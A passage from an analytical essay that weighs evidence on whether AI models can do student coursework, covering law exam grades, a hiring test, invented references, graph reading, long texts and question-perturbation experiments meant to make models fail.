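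Ding and colleagues describe their results as a realistic lower bound on what students could get from AI, because the team used plain prompts and mostly withheld the lecture notes. But a member of the teaching team generated three answers to each exercise and submitted the best one. Recognising the best of three proofs takes knowledge that a struggling student may lack. The team also removed signs of AI writing, such as excessive headings. Only one grader was suspicious while marking.

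Both models did badly on a point-location exercise, using the same wrong approach. Ding and colleagues suggest that teachers may need to set questions that models still struggle with, such as those on geometry. This is another predicted weakness with little evidence behind it. The models hadn't seen the lecture notes, so they may have failed because they lacked the course's methods rather than because of poor spatial reasoning.

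The course also offers some evidence on memorised solutions. To stop students looking up the answer to one exercise, the instructor had disguised a known problem about logical formulas as a problem about circuits, for instance by calling a "clause" an "intermediate wire". o1-preview recognised the problem and answered well, while GPT-4o struggled. To check whether o1-preview was drawing on published solutions, Ding and colleagues tried an exercise that a book had misstated in both its text and its list of corrections, and for which they could find no solution online. On one part of it, o1-preview gave an answer that looked well reasoned but was incoherent.

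They think exposure to similar solutions may explain some of o1-preview's success, but they admit that the evidence is inconclusive. With a single exercise, nobody can tell whether the model failed because the problem was new or because it was hard. A familiar problem of similar difficulty would have been a useful control. It is also unclear how much such exposure should count against the model, since a student who recognised a disguised standard problem would deserve credit.

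### How much the prompt matters

*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, a study of 50 EPFL courses, compared models and prompts on the same 5,579 questions from earlier exams, assignments and exercise sessions. When the researchers took the most common answer from eight prompts, GPT-3.5 got 52.2% right and GPT-4 got 65.8%, a gain of about 14 percentage points.

GPT-4 scored 55.9% with the plainest prompt and 65.1% when the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer. That gain of about nine points was two-thirds as large as the gain from using the better model. A tester who changes the model and the prompt together could therefore credit the model with an improvement that came largely from the prompt. This problem also affected Clay's second attempt at the clinical research exam.

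A student using GPT-4 who knew nothing about the subject would score near 65.8%. One who could recognise some of the right answers might score between that and the 85.1% GPT-4 reached with the best prompt for each question. A prediction that GPT-4 would score below 70% on these questions could therefore be right or wrong depending on the student using it.

The questions contained no images, which probably raised the scores. About 57% of the material the researchers collected didn't qualify for the final set. GPT-4 marked the open-ended answers, including its own. Its marks were close to human graders' on average, but in one course the two averages differed by 26%. Comparing models on a single course would require a more reliable marker.

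GPT-4 did badly on some questions that students answered fairly well, and these typically required mathematical derivations. The models in the study dated from 2023. o1-preview's 92% on an ETH exam full of proofs suggests that this weakness was already shrinking by late 2024, although the comparison is loose because the questions were different.

### Law exams at Maryland

Law schools have run the longest series of these tests. *ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (Choi, Hickman and colleagues, January 2023) reported that ChatGPT had averaged a C+ on four blind-graded exams at the University of Minnesota. Andrew Blair-Stanek and his colleagues at the University of Maryland have since tested OpenAI's models on their own final exams and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'.

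Maryland Carey Law's *Lawless Playground* lists the grades for autumn 2023. Two TaxProf Blog posts that quote the professors' papers, *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* and *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, list the later ones. The table's averages count an A as 4 points and each plus or minus as a third of a point.

| Exams | Model | Grades | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
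| Autumn 2023 | GPT-4-turbo | Three B+, one B, three B−, one C+, one D | 2.70 |
| Spring 2025 | o3 | Three A+, one A, one A−, two B+, one B | 3.79 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Two A+, three A, two A−, one B+ | 3.92 |

TaxProf Blog lists GPT-5.5's grades as "three As, two As", so the two A-minuses are an inference. If those two grades were plain As, the average would be 4.0.

Each term had its own finals, so the questions changed. The curve partly corrects for this because it compares each model with students who took the same exam. Between autumn 2023 and spring 2025, the average rose by more than a full letter grade, which is hard to explain by easier exams or more lenient grading. The professors gave GPT-5.5 a higher reasoning effort setting than o3, but wrote that it did not noticeably outperform o3 and had arguably done worse.

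GPT-5.5 did worse than o3 only if two of o3's low grades are excluded. In administrative law, o3's answer didn't account for the Supreme Court overruling *Chevron*, the precedent on when courts defer to government agencies, because the decision came after its training cutoff. In secured transactions, the professors forgot to give o3 an important part of the instructions. Without those two exams, o3 averages 4.0, slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. But this comparison is generous to o3 because it keeps GPT-5.5's low grades. Without its two lowest grades, GPT-5.5 would average 4.06 and lead again.

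The maximum grade explains part of the lack of progress. GPT-5.5 got the top grade on two exams, so a better model could not have scored higher on those. A better model could have scored higher on the other six, so the maximum can't be the whole explanation. But large gains were impossible, since even eight A-pluses would average only 4.33.

Variation between markers could easily hide a small improvement. The two later rounds differ by a total of only three grade steps across eight exams, equivalent to three A-minuses becoming As. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, Eric Posner, who has compared professors' law exam grades with an AI system's, says he thinks every exam has "a distribution of reasonable grades". He adds that markers' grading drifts as they work through a pile, and that the first paper affects the grades of later ones.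 The spring 2025 marking was also not fully blind. Afterwards, the professors planned to have the registrar paste AI answers, with a few deliberate spelling mistakes, into the normal exam software.

Fixing the prompts' problems with missing cases and instructions should help a model, but extra material doesn't always help. When the professors gave o3 all 70,000 words of one colleague's class notes, it did slightly worse on that exam. This was a single trial, but it suggests that a model given the course materials may not make good use of them.

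A real plateau is also possible. The professors point to similar trends on other legal tests. In a narrow test of contract checking by LegalOn, which sells contract software, GPT-5.5 made 113 errors in 494 checks, while the slightly older GPT-5.4 made 98. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports the model's largest gains in areas such as coding and computer use, which a written law exam hardly tests. Scores on law exams could therefore stay flat while the models improved elsewhere.

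The evidence for a plateau is weak, because eight grades near the top of the scale aren't enough to tell slow progress from none. The professors warn that the result may be noise. A better test would be to give o3 and GPT-5.5 the same exams, mix several answers from each in with the students', and mark them on a finer scale than letter grades. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports that the professors will continue the experiment in future semesters.

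Newer models have already overtaken GPT-5.5. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026), published on 17 September, describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's most powerful model and offers a version set up for legal work. Neither model existed when the Maryland professors gave their spring exams.

### Anthropic's hiring test

A test with no top mark avoids the ceiling that limits law exams. Anthropic has used one since early 2024 to hire engineers who make software run faster. Applicants receive a slow program for a simulated computer chip and try to make it run in fewer clock cycles, or processor steps. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026) describes how he had to redesign the test as Anthropic's own models caught up with the applicants.

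More than 1,000 people have taken the exam, and they may use AI. At first they had four hours. By May 2025, over half of them would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all the human results within the time limit. Hume started the second version, which had a two-hour limit, at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle.

The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped, apparently because it had concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory speed made further improvement impossible. Hume only had to tell it what score was achievable for it to find the trick that gets around the limit, and after two hours it had matched the best human result for that time.

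The same model's score also depended heavily on elicitation. Opus 4.5 got the program down to 1,790 cycles in a casual session. With software that let it spend more computing time on the problem, it reached 1,579 cycles in two hours and 1,487 in eleven and a half. An improved version of that software later brought the count to 1,363, 24% fewer than in the casual session. A tester who had stopped after the casual session would have badly underestimated the model. People with unlimited time could still beat the model when Hume wrote, so Anthropic published the original test as an open challenge.

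For the third version, Hume first tried a simplified form of one of the hardest problems he had solved at work. Opus 4.5 found an approach he hadn't thought of. He changed the problem to block that approach, and the model could no longer find the best solution. Hume still had a "nagging doubt", so he let the model think for longer, and it solved the problem. He blames his choice of topic, because engineers have struggled with this type of problem on many kinds of chip, so the training data probably cover it well.

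Hume then took the opposite approach and wrote puzzles using a tiny, deliberately awkward instruction set, unlike anything engineers normally work with. Opus 4.5 failed the first one, and colleagues confirmed that people less familiar with the problem than he was could outperform the model. Early applicants' scores matched the quality of their past work. Hume regretted losing the realism of the original, which he thought "may be a luxury we no longer have".

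Hume's experience counts against the common advice to make assignments resemble professional work. Many people have often already written about realistic problems, which gives a model more to draw on. Few teachers could use his alternative, though, because a history course, for example, can't easily replace its essays with puzzles about an invented country. The puzzles may also stop working. His previous attempt failed when a model had extra time to think, and Hume doesn't say whether he gave Opus 4.5 extra time on these.

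## Tests of single weaknesses: recent events, references, graphs and long texts

An exam mixes recall, calculation, reading and argument, so a higher mark doesn't show which weakness has gone. But some predictions in the guides are narrow enough to test one at a time. Teachers expected AI to know nothing about recent or local events, to invent its sources, to fail at questions with graphs, and to be unable to read long or newly published books. All four predictions were broadly true of ChatGPT in early 2023.

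### Recent events and local facts

The gap that matters to a student is the time between a model's training cutoff and the day they use it. GPT-4 was already 18 months behind when it came out. The gap is smaller for newer models but hasn't closed. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study that ran its models around New Year 2026, gives cutoffs of August 2025 for GPT-5.2, May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and January 2025 for Gemini 3. GPT-5.2 was therefore about four months behind, and Gemini 3 almost a year.

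A model may lose few marks for not knowing about recent events. At Maryland, o3 got at least a B in administrative law without knowing that the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron*. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) measured the effect of recency more directly in ten models without web search. All ten invented a larger share of their references when asked for "recent and influential" work than when asked for "seminal and foundational" work.

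Web search lets a model answer questions about events after its training cutoff without changing the model. The model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, the system adds text from those pages to the prompt, and the model answers from that text. Paying ChatGPT users got web browsing in 2023, and free users got search in December 2024. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that search is now standard at every major provider.

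Search helps only if somebody has published the facts, the model uses search, and its answer sticks to the information on the pages it finds. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that claims in chatbots' answers were less factual when the retrieved pages did not support them. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) found that agents stopped using their search tools on the hardest biomedical questions. Removing the tools barely changed the score of the worst affected model.

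None of these results comes from marked essays about the news, so the claim that assignments on recent events no longer work against models with search is based mainly on how search works. Models may still do worse in the first hours after an event, when there is little to find and some of it is wrong.

Some local facts are available online. If the council publishes reports on a local pond's water quality, the pond is no harder for a chatbot with search than a famous lake, except that there are fewer pages to find. But no search engine can find what a classmate said on Tuesday or which example the teacher drew on the whiteboard, so the student has to supply those facts.

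Giving a chatbot the material from class used to take a lot of typing, as Dominican's staff had pointed out. Now a student can photograph the whiteboard, upload a page of notes, or give the chatbot a recording to transcribe. If the teacher posts recordings for absent students, the student can use those.

Once a student puts class notes in the prompt, the model can use whatever they contain. If the notes record that the class disagreed about a poem but not why, the model can still make up a plausible reason. Only somebody who was in the room can tell that the reason is wrong, so the assignment then depends on the teacher's memory and is no longer protected if a colleague who wasn't there does the marking.

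### References that don't exist and references that don't fit

A model without search can't look up papers. When asked for one on Brexit and the UK economy, it generates the name of someone who might write about Brexit, then a title that person might choose, then a journal that might publish it. Each part is likely given the parts before it, but nothing checks that the paper exists.

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, measured how often ChatGPT made up references. In the first week of April 2023, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short literature reviews on 42 topics typical of first-year writing courses. They searched for all 636 references and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Of the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained a substantive mistake, such as a wrong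 year or page number. So about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were real and had no such mistakes.

The invented articles nearly always named a real journal, so recognising the journal would not have helped a marker spot them. Book chapters were the worst category. Both models invented 70% of them, though there were only 33 in total.

Word prediction alone could produce the mixture of correct and incorrect references that Walters and Wilder found in ChatGPT's output. Training data repeat a famous reference so often that its correct wording is also the most likely. This would explain why Naser's models did better with foundational works, which other authors cite often. Walters and Wilder thought that if ChatGPT only predicted words, all of its references should be wrong, and they suggested that the software might try to recognise references and copy them exactly.

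Models without search still invent references. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the titles and abstracts of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. They could match 78.3% of the references to a real publication at low reasoning effort and 84.8% at high effort. At high effort, 6.8% had no plausible match. The model had no new information at high effort, so limited ability caused part of the original problem.

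Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of the answers were made up, compared with 35.3% for the five models released in 2026.

The similarity between the 55.4% and GPT-3.5's 55% doesn't show that nothing had improved. Some of the 26 models were very small, and one of those invented 98.4% of its answers. The task was also odd, because in 50 of the 69 passages the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was itself invented. There may have been no real paper that fitted those passages, in which case declining to answer would be sensible. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were invented.

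In the same study, when the models cited a real paper, they usually got the journal and year right, but the author list was correct only about half the time. Typically they gave the right first author and made up the others. Newer models don't always invent fewer references. In Naser's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 56.8% of its references, compared with 48.8% for Haiku 3.5.

Search allows a system to copy a reference from a page instead of predicting it. For *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026), five medical students asked ChatGPT-5 questions based on orthopaedic guidelines, with search available. Of the 2,736 references it gave, the study classed 7.1% as invented, but this included real studies missing from the medical database PubMed. The study didn't record when ChatGPT searched, so some of the invented references may have come from answers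 written without a search.

Only 49% of those references were correct in every detail. The most common error was in the PubMed identification number, which few essays need, so the problem is smaller for a student than that figure implies. Wrong titles, at 31%, would be easier for a marker to notice.

Language models have a similar problem with web addresses. Rao and colleagues tested ten older systems with search, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that between 3% and 13% of the addresses the systems cited had apparently never existed. The fault is easy to repair. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tool for checking links, the share of its links that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A student can also check the links by clicking on them.

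A citation can link to a real paper that doesn't support the claim. Jeong tested agents that could search ten biomedical databases and found that only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations led nowhere. But of the citations that led to a real paper, 15.9% didn't support the claim. One agent gave a roughly correct figure for how well a Covid vaccine worked but cited a real study about eyes.

A language model acting as judge estimated the 15.9% rate, and a second model estimated 10.6%. No human experts checked either figure. Such rates also depend on how much of the source the judge reads. According to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), a checker that reads only the opening of the cited passage can overstate the number of unsupported claims several times over, because the support may come later. Jeong's questions were unsolved research problems, so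 an agent writing a first-year essay might do better.

Even so, the main fault seems to have moved from inventing sources to misusing real ones, a problem Clay had already found in his economics trial. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 beat the average senior trainee on an orthopaedic exam, but a third of its references were invented or misrepresented the source. This happened with both right and wrong answers.

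How much invented references harm a student's mark depends on whether anyone checks them, and experts often don't. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes a scan by the AI-detection company GPTZero that found invented references in 50 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference. The peer reviewers had flagged none of them. Blind marking has so far provided little evidence about the problem, because the Reading researchers deleted the reference lists from GPT-4's essays before submitting them.

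Asking for references is therefore weak protection if the marker only glances at the list. Adshade's requirement for screenshots of the relevant passages was stronger. A student or marker can confirm in seconds that a source exists, but has to read it to check that it supports the claim.

### Graphs, diagrams and drawings

Until October 2023, ChatGPT accepted only text, so if a question depended on a picture, ChatGPT had no access to that picture. To accept images, a model needs an extra component called an encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers that the model can process together with the words. Even with an encoder, the model may still misinterpret the picture.

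In *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (Polverini and Gregorcic, 2023), two physics education researchers at Uppsala University tried ChatGPT's new image-upload feature almost immediately after its release. They used a test of 26 multiple-choice questions about graphs of position, velocity and acceleration, and uploaded a screenshot of each question 60 times, always in a new chat. ChatGPT averaged 41.7%, compared with 47% for 471 students in an earlier study.

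Polverini and Gregorcic then read half of the responses and judged the physics reasoning separately from ChatGPT's description of the graph. The reasoning was correct in about 70% of responses, but the description in only 31%. One question showed a graph of a lift's velocity over time and asked how far the lift moved in three seconds. ChatGPT always chose the right method but got the right answer only 10% of the time. When the researchers replaced the graph with a description in words, ChatGPT answered correctly in all 60 attempts.

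That is good evidence that misreading the picture caused the failure on this question. But whoever writes the description does part of the task by deciding which points on the line matter. A student who can read a graph but doesn't know the physics could still get around this weakness by describing the graph to the model, as the Cheat-a-thon students did.

The researchers and others have kept using the test. The 2024 scores below come from *Evaluating vision-capable chatbots in interpreting kinematics graphs* (2024), and the 2025 scores come from *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks* (Polverini and Gregorcic, 2025).

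| When tested | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | ChatGPT-4 | 41.7% |
| April 2024 | ChatGPT-4 | 42.4% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 58.6% |
| Mid-2025 | GPT-4o | 50.4% |
| Mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2% |
| Mid-2025 | o3 | 88.5% |

The two scores for GPT-4o differ by eight points, which shows how much the set-up can matter. In 2025 the researchers used a later version of the model, sent the questions through a programming interface, and told it to answer "N" if no option seemed right. A gain of 30 points or more is too large for these changes to explain. In spring 2024, six other chatbots scored between 15.6% and 34.7%, while random guessing among the five options would give 20%. A teacher's impression of whether AI could read graphs would have depended heavily on which chatbot they tried.

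Models improved more on some types of picture than on others. On a test of optics diagrams, which requires following light rays through lenses and mirrors, the best score in 2025 was only 51.5%. The graph test is also well known, so some of its questions could have been in the models' training data.

A newer test reduces that worry. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) used new questions about relative motion and gave each one to three models 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, while students averaged 62%. Most of the errors still came from misreading the picture. A model that got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong option each time, so a teacher could find a question that one model reliably gets wrong but another gets right.

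The most striking recent failures involve circuit diagrams. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, gave versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini ten undergraduate questions on digital logic. None of the 21 answers to the first seven questions was correct, but seven of the nine answers to the last three were, for an overall score of 7 out of 30.

One question showed a counter, a circuit that steps through a series of numbers. Its unusual wiring made it count 0, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 before returning to 0. GPT and Claude answered that it counted from 0 to 7 in order, and Gemini that it counted from 0 to 5. They seem to have identified the kind of circuit and described the textbook version. All three got full marks on two questions where the textbook version was the right answer. GPT-4 had made a similar mistake with Landsburg's economics questions.

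The score of zero out of 21 overstates how badly the models read diagrams. Another AI system, Perplexity, marked the answers and gave no partial credit. On two of the seven questions, the models designed circuits that worked but broke restrictions in the instructions, which isn't a visual error. Gemini's output also included a possibly valid objection that the counter diagram didn't specify the timing needed to get the official answer. The paper names the GPT model it tested as GPT-5.2 Pro in one place and GPT-4 in another. The Claude model was Haiku, the smallest in its family.

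Still, the students in the study had trouble spotting the errors. All 24 had taken or were taking a digital logic course, but they accepted a wrong answer as correct in 68% of their judgements on those seven questions.

Drawing a picture is a separate ability from reading one. Since Kenny recommended posters and infographics, companies have added image generators. Their pictures are attractive but can contain errors. *OmniPhys* (2026) asked several of them for physics diagrams. Two got the focus of a convex lens wrong, and two others added lines that didn't belong. All four came out in 2025, so newer ones may do better.

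A model can also draw by writing code, and ChatGPT could plot data this way by spring 2024. Code is much better suited to graphing lab results than to sketching light passing through a lens, so an assignment that asks for "a diagram" may be either easy or fairly hard for AI.

### Long and newly published texts

A language model's context window is the most text it can work with at once, including the question, the conversation so far and its own reply. It is measured in tokens, which are pieces of words that average about three-quarters of an English word. The model behind the first ChatGPT had a window of about 4,000 tokens, or 3,000 words. A student with a 90,000-word book would have had to paste it in at least 30 pieces, and the early pieces would have dropped out of the window long before the end.

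Context windows grew quickly. The standard version of GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a window of about 8,000 tokens, and two months later Anthropic offered 100,000. In February 2024 Google announced a million for Gemini 1.5 Pro, more than enough for *War and Peace*. File uploads then removed the need to paste text, as Clay had forecast.

A model may not receive all of an uploaded book, because some systems search a long file for relevant passages and add only those to the prompt. This works well for a question about page 350, where the answer is in one place, but much less well for a question about how a narrator becomes less trustworthy, because no single passage contains the answer.

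In the simplest kind of long-document test, the tester hides an odd sentence in a long text and asks the model to find it. Leading models could do this almost perfectly by 2024. Tests that require combining several distant passages have been harder, and a model that can find any sentence in a book may still summarise the book's argument badly.

There is little evidence about coursework beyond Maryland's single trial of o3 with a colleague's class notes. Medicine provides some related evidence. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (2026), researchers had GPT and Gemini draft updates to doctors' guidelines for a type of lymphoma. Gemini reported 20 of 23 specific study results correctly and GPT 16 of 26. GPT also took the wrong data from real studies 15 times, and both models tended to exaggerate how strong the evidence was. Some of these errors may have come from finding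 the wrong material rather than misreading the right material, so they are only indirect evidence about long texts.

A new book makes a better test of reading than a classic. A model may seem to have read *Great Expectations* closely when it has only learned from decades of study guides. For a novel published last month, it has to rely on the text and perhaps a few reviews. But the student has to give the model the text in a usable file, and a 300-page printed book would take about 150 photographs. This is an obstacle, though the first student to photograph the book can share the pictures with everyone else.

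To test whether a text's length causes a model's mistakes, a teacher could write ten questions about a new book that each require two passages from different chapters. The model would answer them once with the whole book in the prompt and once with only the relevant passages. If it does well only with the passages, it can connect them but has trouble finding them in the full book. If it does badly both times, shortening the book wouldn't help.

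The table gives a verdict on each prediction. The one on long texts is the least certain.

| Predicted weakness | Obstacle | What changed it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent events and local facts | Access | Web search for facts that are online; uploaded notes and recordings for classroom facts | Overtaken by an added tool, if the student supplies what isn't online |
| References | Access to a catalogue, and ability to match sources to claims | Better models, more reasoning and web search | Weaker but still measurable, mainly as real sources that don't support the claim |
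| Graphs, diagrams and drawings | Access until October 2023, then ability | Image input, then better models | Weaker but still measurable, especially for unusual diagrams and drawings |
| Long or newly published texts | Mainly access | Larger context windows and file uploads | Overtaken by larger windows and uploads for finding facts; unsettled for arguments that run through a whole book |

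## Experiments that alter questions to make models fail

Several researchers have looked for AI-resistant coursework by taking questions a model can answer, changing their structure, wording or a few characters, and measuring how far the score falls. If a model answers a question correctly and then fails when one feature is changed, that change probably caused the failure.

A complete experiment would also give both versions to students, because a change that makes a question harder for everyone doesn't make it AI-resistant. Suppose a rewrite lowers a model's score from 90% to 50%. If students' marks fall from 80% to 75%, the model's score has dropped 35 points more than theirs. If students' marks fall to 45%, the model's score has dropped only five points more than theirs and is still higher.

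Experimenters also need to run the unaltered questions a second time. The model got some of the chosen questions right by luck, so regression to the mean would lower its score a little even if the wording stayed the same.

Changing one thing at a time also helps. One of Bonacorsi's original multiple-choice questions was which practice gives the least biased estimate of a machine learning model's performance. In the "AI-resistant" version, somebody compares many settings, picks the best and reports its score as the final result. The question is then which statement about that score is most accurate. GPT-4's stated confidence fell from 94% to 73%. But the scenario, the task and all four options had changed, so nobody can tell which change mattered, or whether students would also find the new version harder.

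### Structural changes to programming tasks

In *Designing LLM-Resistant Programming Assignments*, McDanel and Novak (2025) gave complete, multi-part homework assignments to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet. The assignments came from Nifty Assignments, a collection that computer science teachers share with each other. Claude Sonnet consistently did best, but results varied widely between assignments. All three models had trouble with some assignments, particularly those with visual elements. They also often ignored requirements, wrote code with subtle errors, and struggled with tasks tied to a specific context.

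Starter code and test cases improved the results of the more advanced models. A teacher could therefore make an assignment harder for AI by leaving them out, but beginners rely on them too. Without tests, a student may not learn that a program is wrong until it is marked.

*Evaluating Code Generation of LLMs in Advanced Computer Science Problems* (2025) found that models often recognised which algorithm an advanced assignment needed but had difficulty adapting it to particular constraints. They tended to write a popular rule-of-thumb method instead of following the instructions. GPT-4 failed Landsburg's economics questions in a similar way, by answering the familiar version. The 2025 paper suggests that teachers add constraints or variations to known algorithms. However, the researchers did little to improve the prompts, and a student who pointed out the missed constraint might have got a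 better answer.

Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, took McDanel and Novak's advice into account and still found AI-resistant problems hard to write. Their problems used Dafny, a language in which programmers write code along with a formal specification of what it should do, and a tool checks that the two match. ChatGPT could immediately solve many complex existing exercises, so the researchers wrote their own from scratch and adjusted them over five pilot sessions. They fixed parts of each program in advance to leave fewer possible solutions, a strategy they credit to McDanel and Novak.

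Fourteen master's students at the University of Porto then had 30 minutes for each of two problems, one with GPT-4.1 and one without AI. They averaged 17.39 out of 20 with the model and 9.36 without it. All 14 passed with the model, but only five without it. One student pasted in a whole file with the words "solve this" and got correct solutions to both halves of the problem. The paper reports an average gain of 5.04 points, but its averages differ by 8.03, which is also the midpoint of its confidence interval.

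Five rounds of adjustment produced problems that most students failed alone but every student passed with AI. The students never attempted an easier, unaltered version, so the experiment can't show how much the redesign lowered the model's score.

The second half of each problem, which required students to write the specification as well as the code, was slightly more resistant to the model. Students with the model averaged 15.26 on it, compared with 19.52 on the first half. Carreira and colleagues suggest that teachers set more exercises on specifications. But students without AI averaged only 8.82 on the second half, so the model still added more than six points.

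Students can also use AI well more easily in Dafny than in a history essay, because Dafny's checker shows them when an answer is wrong. Twelve of the 14 students pasted its error messages back into the chat.

### Linked steps

*Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems* recommends making the answer to each problem the input to the next. It offers a proof that this makes an assessment more resistant to AI. The proof assumes that language models do worse as the number of reasoning steps grows and that a long chain of problems can exceed the context window. The paper describes these limits as architectural and unlikely to disappear if developers only make models larger.

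The context-window premise is weak now that some models' windows are far larger than most course projects. The premise about reasoning steps deserves a calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and every step must be right, its chance of getting through *n* steps is *pⁿ*. For ten steps:

*0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35*

*0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90*

A model that is right 90% of the time on each step will therefore usually fail the chain, while one that is right 99% of the time will usually complete it. The weaker model's chance of getting every step right falls below half at the seventh step, and the better model's at the 69th. The teacher would need an assignment about ten times as long to get the same protection against the better model.

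The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. But a model can check its work, and a student can run the code after each step. If they correct half of the errors, the success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, and the chance of getting all ten steps right rises from 35% to 60%. Errors may also cluster, because a model that misunderstands the data at the start is likely to make repeated errors in that attempt. For the same overall error rate, its other attempts would then contain fewer errors, so more attempts would be completely right than the formula predicts.

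The same arithmetic applies to students. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and a student gets it right 90% of the time. On a chain of ten steps, the model gets them all right about 90% of the time and the student about 35%, so the gap grows from 9 percentage points to about 55. Linking steps magnifies whatever gap already exists, so if the model is better at each step, linking them helps students who cheat.

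The paper's evidence comes from the grades of 117 students in three data science courses. The study didn't test a model on the linked project. In one course, the average project mark was 91.47 in 2024, when the project was open-ended. After the teacher introduced linked questions in 2025, the average was 78.58 according to the text but 89.66 according to a table. The table's figure is less than two points below the 2024 average. Even the larger drop may only mean that the new project was harder, since students could use AI in both years.

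A better argument for the design is that marks on linked projects had a correlation of 0.925 with marks on supervised exams, compared with 0.671 for short take-home knowledge checks. If students had simply handed the projects to AI, their marks would probably be less closely related to what they could do alone. But strong students may also be better at directing AI and spotting its mistakes. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.954 between the linked projects and the ordinary take-home work, whose marks it describes as inflated by AI.

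None of this supports the claim that the limit is intrinsic, and Hume's hiring test, in which Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving a program for hours, counts against it. Researchers could test the claim directly by giving a model ten problems separately, each with the correct input, and then as a chain in which it had to use its own answers. If its success rate on the chain were close to the product of its success rates on the separate problems, the chain would be harder only because errors accumulate. A much lower rate would suggest that long chains cause a further difficulty, and a higher rate would suggest that the model was correcting itself.

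### Altered wording and look-alike characters

Other researchers keep the task the same but change the text a computer receives. Salim, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Impeding LLM-assisted Cheating in Introductory Programming Assignments via Adversarial Perturbation*, tried ten kinds of alteration on programming problems from the University of Arizona. Some swapped words for synonyms or rephrased sentences. Others deleted text or replaced letters with similar-looking characters from other alphabets, which computers encode differently.

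The older models in the study often failed even on unaltered problems. None of the five completely solved any problem from the first programming course, possibly because many of those problems contained diagrams or required exact file names and output. On short problems from the second course, the best model, GitHub Copilot, averaged 51.5%.

The researchers then paid 30 students who had already passed both courses to solve three assignments each with ChatGPT. Where an alteration deleted text, they replaced the missing text with a picture of it, so the student could still read it but would not copy it. They dropped one student who had used GPT-4, so all the remaining students had used GPT-3.5.

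The paper's headline result is that the alterations together reduced correctness by 77%. That figure counts only the most damaging alteration for each assignment, which the researchers identified after seeing the results. Single alterations reduced the average score by between 0% and 31%. Some versions had only three students, so some alterations probably came out worst by chance. On all six assignments, an alteration had also worked well against GPT-3.5 in earlier tests.

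Students noticed something odd in 49 of 72 cases, but noticing made almost no difference to how much the alterations lowered scores on average. Replacing characters throughout the question was the easiest alteration to see, and 14 of 16 students noticed it, but it also lowered scores the most. In 32 of the 49 cases, students relied on ChatGPT to get around the problem. When students rewrote the faulty or missing part of the answer themselves, the alteration had no effect.

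GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on 281 of 1,113 altered prompts and lower on 107. GPT-4 was also somewhat better at the unaltered problems, so its higher scores can't be attributed only to better resistance to the alterations. Salim and colleagues warned that their method might work only temporarily.

By May 2026, some of the same researchers had found that simple character swaps no longer worked well. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (Alexander, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) reports that models still correctly answered a textbook question after nearly every character had been disguised and even people had trouble reading it. The models seem to have recognised the question from what was left.

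The researchers therefore first changed a detail of the question, such as a number, and then disguised only that detail. One well-known puzzle asks whether someone with an 8-gallon jug of water and two smaller jugs can measure out 4 gallons. In the altered version, a person reads the jug's size as 6 gallons, but Gemini didn't recognise the character used for the 6 and solved the puzzle for 8 gallons. With this method, the researchers got wrong answers from ChatGPT and Gemini on all 69 text-only questions from a discrete mathematics course. They needed fewer than two attempts per question on average, though one question took 12 attempts with Gemini.

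Those results probably overstate the effect on marks. The researchers kept altering a question until the model failed, so some failures could be due to chance. They also counted an answer as wrong if it solved a slightly different problem. One question asked whether the product of 7*x* and *y* is irrational when *x* is a nonzero rational number and *y* is irrational. ChatGPT missed the disguised 7 and proved the result for *xy* instead, an error a student could fix by adding one character.

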